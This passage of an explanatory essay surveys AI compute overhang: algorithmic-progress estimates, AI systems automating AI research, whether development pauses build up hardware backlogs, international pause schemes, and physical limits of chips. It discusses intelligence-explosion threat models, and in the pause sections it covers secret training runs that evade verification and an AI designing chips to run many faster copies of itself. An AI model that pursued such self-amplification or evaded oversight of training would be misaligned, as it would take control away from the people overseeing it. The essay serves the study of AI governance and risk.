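The hardware would also need enough memory. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses needs one byte of storage, a simulated brain would take up 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming card can hold. A good algorithm might not need to represent every synapse, but nobody knows how far it could compress them. It might also be a poor fit for present chips, which work best on large batches of identical multiplications. Byrnes accepts that these chips wouldn't be ideal but thinks they would work well enough after some software effort. Graphics chips, originally designed for drawing pictures, have already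 been adapted to run AI.

The estimates also cover only one lifetime of learning, not the evolution that produced the learning algorithm. Researchers will have to search for a learning algorithm themselves. A thousand complete training runs would cost $28 million on Byrnes's figures, which would make the search affordable, but fifty times as much on Carlsmith's central estimate.

### Is intelligence a single discovery?

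AI Impacts discusses a more general version of this reasoning, which it calls the "one algorithm" argument. If a technology is simple, people may discover it in only a few steps, perhaps one, so each step brings more progress and a discontinuity is more likely. If intelligence is one simple algorithm, AI could improve enormously on the day somebody finds it.

AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things but discontinuities have been rare, so simplicity alone can't make one likely. Anyone who thinks intelligence is simpler than all those earlier inventions needs a strong reason, and AI Impacts didn't know of one.

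Byrnes points to the cortex as evidence for a single insight. The cortex's uniformity is better evidence than the size of the genome, though neuroscientists still disagree about what its layers do. The size of the genome is weak evidence because the human genome contains roughly 750 megabytes of information, far more than the code of a typical program for training language models, so it could specify many separate tricks.

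Byrnes accepts that people rarely find a very profitable invention many years after it became possible, but he gives examples such as wheels on suitcases. A harder objection is that an incomplete version of the algorithm should appear before the complete one. If the incomplete version is useful, companies will invest in it and improve it, and ability will rise in stages. Byrnes answers that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that lets a new method do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of effort. He can't think of one, though he does mention the possibility of ten thousand small obstacles. The history of language models, described below, looks a good deal like that.

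Byrnes's premise about language models has also become harder to defend since 2025. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof went beyond existing human knowledge, in a field where he expected language models to be useful assistants at most. Mathematics is a favourable case because computers can check the answers. Still, the more language models can do when a better method arrives, the smaller the jump from them to the new system will be. Language models may also discover that method themselves.

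A famous insight may have only a modest practical effect. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, is one of the most widely used calculations in computing. For n data points, the standard fast method takes about n log n operations. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), OpenAI proved in November that about n√(log n) operations are enough in the standard theoretical model, and that no method in it can do better.

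The new method therefore reduces the number of steps by a factor of √(log n). For a billion data points the logarithm (to base 2) is about 30, so the new method takes at most about 5.5 times fewer steps. If each step takes six times as long, the new method is slower. A hundredfold reduction would require 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ data points, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The old method was already close to the best possible, so even a perfect replacement couldn't be much faster. For AI, nobody knows the best possible method, and the brain is the main evidence that present methods are far from it.

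### What better software has done on the same machines

Chess is a good test for an overhang because the rules don't change and people still know how fast the old computers were. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke measured how well Stockfish 8, a much later program, plays when limited to the computation an old machine could do. He found that it would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, so many homes and offices had enough hardware to play that well three years before Deep Blue's victory. Hippke estimated the total gain from better software at about a factor of 100.

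A 1994 computer could run Stockfish 8, but nobody in 1994 could have written it, because developing it took far more computation than running it. Its developers tested small changes by having many modern computers play enormous numbers of games. Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks, the technology behind language models, lose more strength on slow hardware than traditional programs do.

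For language models, the best-documented case is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who puts the original training cost at about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on 22 tests for about $73, in three hours on eight H100s. By March, Bansal (2026) reported in *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* a time of about two hours.

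Some of the 600-fold fall in cost by January came from cheaper hardware. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests a rough breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (code that uses the chips better) × 8 (better training data) = 600.

On this account, software and data together contributed a factor of 100. Other estimates are higher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a 700-fold fall in training time between 2019 and 2026. They measure how well the model predicts text, whereas Karpathy used test scores.

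A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun shows how such gains build up. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight H100s. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup on identical hardware.

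The chips could have run the final version in 2024, so in a sense there was an overhang. But the gain took 36 people and 77 steps, and the average step made training only about 4.6% faster. METR classed most of the improvements as shallow or moderate, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting. Together these made training about 21 times faster. One of the few breakthroughs was Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers of much larger models later adopted.

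METR also found that contestants gained a factor of 6.7 by importing published techniques, 3.0 by adapting existing work, and only 1.6 from ideas invented for the contest. A newcomer who knew the literature could have made the first gain almost at once. Sudden catch-up like this is possible wherever a method has had little attention, but not for companies already using the best published techniques.

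Byrnes draws a different conclusion from the history of language models. He thinks that, apart from the transformer (the neural network design most language models have used since about 2018), better learning methods have brought no more than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from better data and from fitting code to particular hardware, which can help only up to a limit. So he thinks researchers usually get close to an approach's best performance soon after adopting it, and would do the same with a new one. He calls this weak evidence. His conclusion also depends on the new approach needing little data and computation, as he expects of a brain-like one.

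### Do the gains depend on large machines?

Several groups have estimated how much more useful a given amount of computation becomes each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, 2025), which included newer models, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, because some of the gains come from better data.

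*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives higher figures, but for a different quantity. It estimates that the training computation needed to match an earlier model falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. The commenter argued that their developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency.

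In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. These figures are for running a model, and the drop partly reflects cheaper chips. Byrnes thinks running costs are falling mainly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. If so, the large model has to be built first, and the low price is not evidence that a small machine could have reached the same score without it.

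A hundredfold gain overnight would equal only about four years of progress if the trend is threefold a year, or about two and a half years if it is sixfold. A single advance would have to make computation about 60 million times more useful to equal ten years of sixfold progress.

Another difficulty for the basement scenario is that the largest gains so far may have needed large amounts of computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by the threefold yearly rate. They trained small models with and without certain innovations and compared how much computation each version needed. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates from other research for what they couldn't test still left the total below a hundredfold.

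They attribute most of the gap to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2023, they estimate a factor of 352 for this change. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the progress they can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

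The extrapolation is long, since the transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend would change the result greatly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had tested for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. The speedrun gives mixed evidence. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of Gundlach's team, reports that its improvements work about equally well on small and larger models. But the post also uses the contest's total gain of roughly 30-fold to estimate all the progress on models of this size between 2019 and 2026. That is only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed, much less than the estimates for the largest models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is a more practical example. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours,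 compared with 31 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1-405B, but the innovations that helped it most work best at large scale.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, people with small machines have gained far less from better software than the headline rates imply. They may also struggle to discover the next big improvement, because it could look unremarkable in a small experiment.

For companies with large data centres, though, the same finding makes a jump easier to imagine. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers were about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2017, and that the advantage grew as developers bought more chips. If researchers had kept using LSTMs until 2023 and only then discovered the transformer, the whole 352-fold gain would have been available at once, equal to more than five years of progress at threefold a year. A similar discovery today could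 be run on even larger machines. A sudden gain from software therefore seems more likely in a big company's data centre than in a basement, unless the new method is very different from current ones.

### AI that improves AI software

The gains so far have come mostly from human researchers. If AI could do their work, each software improvement would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, examines whether this loop could speed up on a fixed stock of hardware.

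In one simple model, progress consists of research papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of software efficiency needs two papers, so it takes two months. The same hardware can then run two AIs. If the second doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months. If the number of papers triples again to 18, four AIs take four and a half months. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

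Forethought expresses this with a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Each new doubling of the software takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is 1 the time stays the same. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still adds up to a 32-fold improvement in ten months. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Taken literally, the model then reaches infinity in under three months. In reality r would fall as the software approached whatever limits exist.

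Past data give a wide range for r. Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. Allowing for kinds of improvement that these figures leave out, Eth and Davidson guess that r is currently between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stops growing, so their range includes both outcomes.

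How far such a loop could go depends on how inefficient the initial software is. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. They start from 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning, which also follows from Carlsmith's central estimate. They assume that a future model will take 10²⁹ FLOP to train and that its computations are as useful as the brain's. Matching the brain's efficiency would then reduce training compute by five orders of magnitude.

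They add another 4 to 12 for going beyond the brain, because people spend little of their lives in concentrated study, much of what they learn from is poor, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

These numbers are very rough, as the note acknowledges, and the largest part of the total is also the least certain. The first five orders of magnitude depend on how much computation the starting model uses. If the starting point is GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they shrink to little more than one, and the midpoint of the total falls to about 9. Either figure would leave a great deal of room for improvement, but neither shows how quickly anyone could achieve it or whether it would come in large steps.

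The main objection to the feedback loop is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need computation. The historical estimates of r come from a period when researchers had more hardware every year, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

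Forethought has several replies. More efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers might choose their experiments better, or work on things that need little training, such as the software tools around a model. Long training runs could also get shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model better.

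Small experiments are less helpful if the important improvements only show up at scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough training computation to use them. Automated researchers could then invent excellent methods but gain little from them until more chips arrived. But as the transformer example suggests, data centres that are already large might benefit from a new method immediately. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore concludes that such algorithms could support either side of the argument.

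In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), AI agents based on OpenAI and Anthropic models spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Their best run took 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. This took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or about $28,000 at $2 an hour. For the timed version, METR (2026) very roughly estimates that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's leaves out the human contestants' use of chips. Still, the agents clearly needed a lot of computation for a small gain on a problem that people had already worked on for a long time.

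Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop could already sustain itself. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Each additional point on the index takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year in recent years, so the researchers assumed that 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each new point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

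To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the 15% threshold, and the true figure is probably lower because the survey answers were probably too optimistic. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point is growing. For the newest models, the effect could be closer to 15%, particularly as progress at the frontier has sped up in 2026.

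## Would pausing AI development build up an overhang?

Now that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, several companies and research groups have proposed ways to slow or halt development. A long-standing objection is that a halt would cause a jump in AI progress, because the hardware that built up in the meantime (the "pause overhang") could be used for much larger training runs as soon as the halt ended.

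AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, describes a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities, which then ends completely. Capabilities stay flat for five years, then rise extremely fast until they are back on the old trend. This needn't be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, because the rise doesn't take AI above that trend. But people would still experience years of progress in a short time, with little chance to study one level of capability before the next arrived.

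### The case for moving early

Some people conclude that it is safer to develop AI early, before unused hardware can build up. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023, quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman*), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They thought early arrival was more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", which would leave more time to solve safety problems by experiment.

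Commenters on the post disagreed about what this meant. One objected that companies in 2023 could still spend far more on computation, so an AGI built then would have had plenty of room to grow. Another thought Altman was comparing our world with one that put off work on AGI for ten years, by which time a small cluster or even a laptop might be able to run it. The second reading makes better sense of the claim, which events since 2023 partly support. Developers kept building larger models, and by 2026 they wanted more chips than factories could supply, so little spare capacity had built up.

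Hadshar and Lintz make this argument more fully in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They think the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, and that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge it. They would also give up some time before the takeoff to have more time during it, which they value more.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists an overhang among 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In this scenario, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and the accumulated gains bring "explosive advances in AI" when it ends. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can control them. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. The list also includes a temporary pause becoming permanent,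 in which case nobody would ever use the accumulated gains.

Bostrom tentatively favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A pause at that stage would increase the number of copies that could run on the day of release. If the world's AI hardware grows 3.4-fold a year, close to its recent rate, a six-month pause would multiply that number by 1.8, and a two-year pause by 12.

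Fortune (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

### How much would build up in two years?

Suppose developers stop enlarging their training runs for two years. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, it will become 3.4², or about 12, times as large. If nobody buys AI chips during the pause, only chip design can improve. Assuming a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, the same budget will then buy 1.3², or about 1.7, times as much after the pause. Research on training methods may also continue. If it keeps producing the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI's researchers estimated for 2012 to 2023, it will multiply either figure by nine.

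| What continues during the two years | Physical computation in the next run | Effective compute in the next run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research on methods | 12 times | 104 times |
| Chip production only | 12 times | 12 times |
| Chip design and research on methods | 1.7 times | 15 times |
| Chip design only | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |

The first two rows assume that a developer keeps the same share of the world's chips, and the last two assume that it keeps the same budget. All figures are relative to the last run before the pause. Without a pause, the developer would still have reached the 104-fold gain, but over the course of two years.

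A backlog of chips also shortens a training run of any given size. Suppose the last run before the pause took 100 days. With 12 times the hardware, a run twice as large would take 17 days, one four times as large would take 33, and one 12 times as large would take 100. A cautious developer could do all three in succession within 150 days of the pause ending. Without the pause, it could have started the largest run on that same date and finished 100 days later.

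In this case, a two-year pause delays the largest model by only 50 days and cuts the time for studying the intermediate models from about two years to less than five months. For safety, the short delay would not make up for the lost study time. But this result depends on chip production and research on methods continuing throughout the pause, and on no runs failing.

Much larger estimates exist. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post written in August 2023, argues that a pause would slow progress in everything AI needs. One reader replied that a three-year pause would allow a 32,000-fold increase in the largest run:

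4³ (better chips) × 4³ (better methods) × 2³ (larger budgets) ≈ 32,800.

The reader based the factor for chips on two Nvidia gaming cards, taking the RTX 4090 to be four times as good as the 3090 at running models and assuming three more steps of that size in three years, which gives 64. But Nvidia released those cards about two years apart, and at that pace the factor is 8. The reader also assumed that methods improve at least as fast as chips, and that companies become willing to spend twice as much on a single run every year, even while such runs are illegal. With the table's assumptions and a constant budget, chips improve by a factor of 2.2 over three years and methods by a factor of 27, or 59 combined. If research on methods also stops, only the factor of 2.2 remains.

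### Would chip makers and researchers carry on?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* predicts that a pause would reduce investment in chip design, chip factories and research, and that fewer people would enter the field. Many of the delayed advances depend on one another, so developers would have to make some of them in sequence after the pause, perhaps as slowly as if there had been no pause. The author cites the 2023 chip shortage as evidence that manufacturers expand cautiously even during a boom, and argues that they would be even more cautious after losing their largest customers.

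The reader who calculated the 32,000-fold figure objected that Nvidia has other customers, and that people would still want to run existing models. This objection is stronger in 2026. By the estimates above, the five best-resourced developers have less than half of the world's AI computing power, and developers use roughly half of their chips for training and research. So training and research at those five developers take up less than about a quarter of the total. The developers could use those chips to serve customers instead, who already want more than the developers can supply. Investment might still fall, since investors pay for chips partly because they expect better models. But a rule that limited only training would probably leave most chip production in place.

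Accumulated hardware is not enough to make AI progress jump. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or companies evade it, and if progress can then largely catch up. At one extreme, developers return at once to the curve they would have followed without the restriction. At the other, they resume at the old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind permanently. He expects an outcome between the two but doesn't know where.

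As one test, he asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of computation. If methods improve threefold a year, GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have achieved about as much in 2018 as 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP did in 2022, when OpenAI trained the model. Plentiful hardware alone would not have produced GPT-4 four years early. So if research on methods stopped during a pause, progress would only partly catch up afterwards.

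A developer that jumped straight to a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times the size of GPT-4's, might waste much of the computation. Stein-Perlman thinks such a run would go better if the same team had done one a tenth as large a year earlier. Developers also have a financial reason to scale up in steps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion. A thousandfold expansion would therefore cost at least $10 trillion, with very uncertain returns. After a pause, many of the chips would already exist, but a company would still have to take them away from profitable work.

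AI progress also speeds up further progress, because better models bring in revenue, investment, staff and data, and help with research. A pause would interrupt much of this, so Stein-Perlman thought full catch-up even less likely. But a pause may no longer interrupt the help with research. According to Fortune, OpenAI's agents now produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. If a rule stopped only larger training runs, those agents could keep looking for better methods during the pause, though they might find fewer of the methods that prove useful only in very large runs.

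### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

Heninger searched two collections of historical data for past examples of this. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production. AI Impacts' own collection has 21 case studies, mostly of record performance. He looked through several hundred graphs for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. A case counted only if something outside the technology caused the pause and the recovery came from better inputs, such as engines or materials. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again. He found no good examples.

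The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, as the Second World War turned industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose very fast for two years, but they didn't quite reach the pre-war trend before progress paused again. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds four jumps by jet cars, each equal to 12 to 25 years of earlier progress, but none exceeds ten years if one fits a single straight line to the whole history.

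Interwar navies are a more doubtful example of an overhang. The battleship limits set by the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 lapsed in 1936, and within a few years the United States was building warships very quickly. Heninger found something like an overhang in the total tonnage of the US navy, and perhaps Italy's, but not in that of the other great powers. The data contained large errors. A country's tonnage also depends mostly on how much it chooses to spend, and the Second World War explains the American boom better than a backlog of technology does.

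The graph for optical fibre has the expected shape, a delay followed by a larger gain, but the technology itself caused the delay. The fourth generation of cables took longer and brought a larger gain because it needed three design changes at once. Alcohol is an example of a ban that ended, since the United States prohibited it from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general kept improving. Heninger found no usable data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

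This is fairly good evidence that technologies don't usually catch up after an interruption. It is weaker evidence about AI, because only pauses with an outside cause test the idea, and Heninger doesn't count how many of his graphs show such a pause. A commenter at AI Impacts adds that progress in many technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI progress may be limited by computation, which gets cheaper with or without a pause.

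The land speed record supports this objection. Fast cars needed better engines, and the aircraft industry paid for those engines while nobody was breaking records. AI has less of this outside support because the AI industry is itself one of the main customers for the chips it depends on. A pause that greatly reduced demand for AI would slow the improvement of those chips.

Heninger also doubts that bans end as abruptly as the argument requires. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. After a conference at Asilomar the following year, strict guidelines replaced the halt, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors, who might come back quickly, and researchers, who would take longer to recruit again. He thinks AI progress would most likely resume at a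 similar or slower rate, though he still considers an overhang plausible.

### Does an overhang justify speed?

Even if a pause would build up unused hardware, rushing may not be safer. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that keeping all the hardware busy would not guarantee gradual change. An AI that needs a large fraction of the world's computers might design better algorithms and chips, which could soon allow a thousand faster AIs to run. Soares and Yudkowsky see a lot of room for such gains, because a person runs on about 100 watts while a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. They add that the hardware used to train an AI could afterwards run copies of it.

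These replies are no more certain than the estimates of how fast software can improve and how much extra copies of an AI add. Soares and Yudkowsky's main objection doesn't depend on those estimates. They argue that nobody knows how to build AIs that reliably care about what their designers want, and they see no reason why building more capable AIs sooner would solve that problem.

They also call Altman's argument an excuse, because he later rushed to build computing hardware. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a forum post, makes the same complaint. According to Epoch AI, Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Extra chips don't create an overhang while developers are using all of them, but they do increase the jump in AI progress that a later discovery or pause could cause. The plan is therefore hard to reconcile with a serious worry about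 overhang.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause clearly gains time if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it. Opponents therefore have to show that researchers learn much more from stronger models, and that the rebound would leave them less time with those models than steady progress would. If steady progress through the dangerous stage takes about two years, developers would have to use up the backlog within months, or a year at most, for the pause to do harm. The 150-day schedule above is fast enough, but the author doubts that developers could use up any sizeable backlog so quickly.

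### How the rule is written

The size of an overhang depends heavily on what a restriction covers and how it ends. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, the AI company Anthropic says it wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It expects that it would join in if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It says a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but doesn't propose answers.

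These conditions apply to AI developers, so chip factories could keep running, as in the first two rows of the table. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who continues while others pause could take the lead. Verification matters more as the backlog grows, because with 12 times the hardware available, a secret run could be much larger or finish much sooner.

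Stein-Perlman advises anyone who designs a limit on training to plan for what comes after it. He suggests safety audits of training runs, or a ceiling that rises gradually, instead of one that expires. Altman also supported something like a rising ceiling in a 2023 statement, saying that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast training computation grows. If chip production grew faster than training computation under such a limit, the limit would itself create some of the overhang that Altman warned about.

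Raising the ceiling gradually can spread the catch-up over a longer period, but it can't remove the backlog without a spell of unusually fast growth. Suppose a two-year pause has left a 12-fold backlog and hardware still grows 3.4-fold a year. If the ceiling also rises 3.4-fold a year, there is no leap, but the backlog never shrinks and anyone who breaks the rule can use it. If the ceiling instead doubles every three months, the backlog disappears in about 19 months, but the largest permitted run grows 16-fold a year during that time.

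AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) goes further, presenting a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario but doesn't predict it. Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that each country would audit the other's data centres. Auditors in chip factories would make sure new chips went to the inspected sites, so the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under audit. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team behind the plan gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

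Plan A therefore tracks new chips but doesn't stop their production. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040, while the deal held software back. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

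The fivefold figure is an estimate that isn't based on any historical case, so these durations are very uncertain. Davidson's concern doesn't depend on the exact number. If a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented a software-driven explosion, the extra chips could make one possible. Unused algorithms would also accumulate, because companies would publish new ones and an international consortium would ban those it considered too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could then apply all the banned algorithms at once.

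The plan's safeguard is a threat to destroy a cheating country's hardware. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other country could attack them, and each country's chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. A government that destroyed the cheater's data centres would risk losing its own, and the cheater could copy its models elsewhere before the attack.

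Davidson suggests instead banning new chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. That would stop the hardware backlog from growing, but better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Large models that reason in readable text may also be safer than small, highly efficient ones that reason in a form people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but he would start by freezing hardware because that is easier to reverse. A government can allow chip production again later, but if it has let the stock grow ten-thousandfold, it will struggle to persuade the owners to destroy the extra chips.

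## What does physics allow ordinary chips to do?

Chip design could keep improving even if nobody bought AI chips during a pause. But it can't improve forever, because physics sets a minimum on the energy each operation uses. If today's chips use far more than that minimum, a very capable AI might design much better ones. If they are already close to it, a leap in hardware would have to come from making more chips or building a different kind of machine.

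Engineers measure how far chips are from their physical limits in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), the number of floating-point operations a chip can do with one joule, which is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. Nearly all of this energy turns into heat, so cooling limits how fast a chip can run.

### How a chip computes and where the energy goes

A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on or off. In CMOS circuits, one kind of transistor connects a wire to the power supply, which makes the wire a 1, and a complementary kind connects it to ground, which makes it a 0. The wire's voltage controls other transistors. A few transistors make up a logic gate, such as an AND gate, which outputs a 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

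Engineers build arithmetic circuits from these gates. A circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers does long multiplication in binary, using 16 AND gates to multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other and 12 adders to sum the results. The number of digit pairs grows with the square of the length, so multiplying 16-bit numbers takes roughly 16 times as much circuitry as multiplying four-bit ones.

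Switching a wire from 0 to 1 requires charging it. The power supply has to deliver CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it takes up per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Half of this energy turns into heat as the wire charges, and the other half as it discharges. Halving the voltage therefore saves three quarters of the energy.

Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹² farads per centimetre. Filling and emptying one millimetre of wire at 0.7 volts costs

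0.2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.7² ≈ 10⁻¹³ joules,

or about 100 femtojoules. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical costs for modern chips:

| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |
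| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes 80,000 femtojoules (16 bits at 5,000 femtojoules each), enough energy for more than 500 operations. So a chip wastes most of its energy if it fetches a number and uses it only once. This is another reason to run hundreds of copies of a model in step.

Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion older, flat transistors would waste 520 watts this way in a chip designed for 700 watts. In the 2010s manufacturers moved to FinFETs, in which the controlling electrode wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current much better. At one published leakage rate for FinFETs, the same number of transistors would waste only a hundredth of a watt. Leakage now wastes little power, but it still prevents designers from lowering the voltage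 much further.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is the capacitance being switched, V is the voltage, and f is the clock frequency, or steps per second. For decades, engineers could raise f without overheating the chip because transistors kept shrinking. Suppose all dimensions and the voltage shrink by a factor of 1.4. C then falls by a factor of 1.4 and V² by a factor of two, so each transistor uses half as much power even with a clock 1.4 times as fast. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the heat per square centimetre stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

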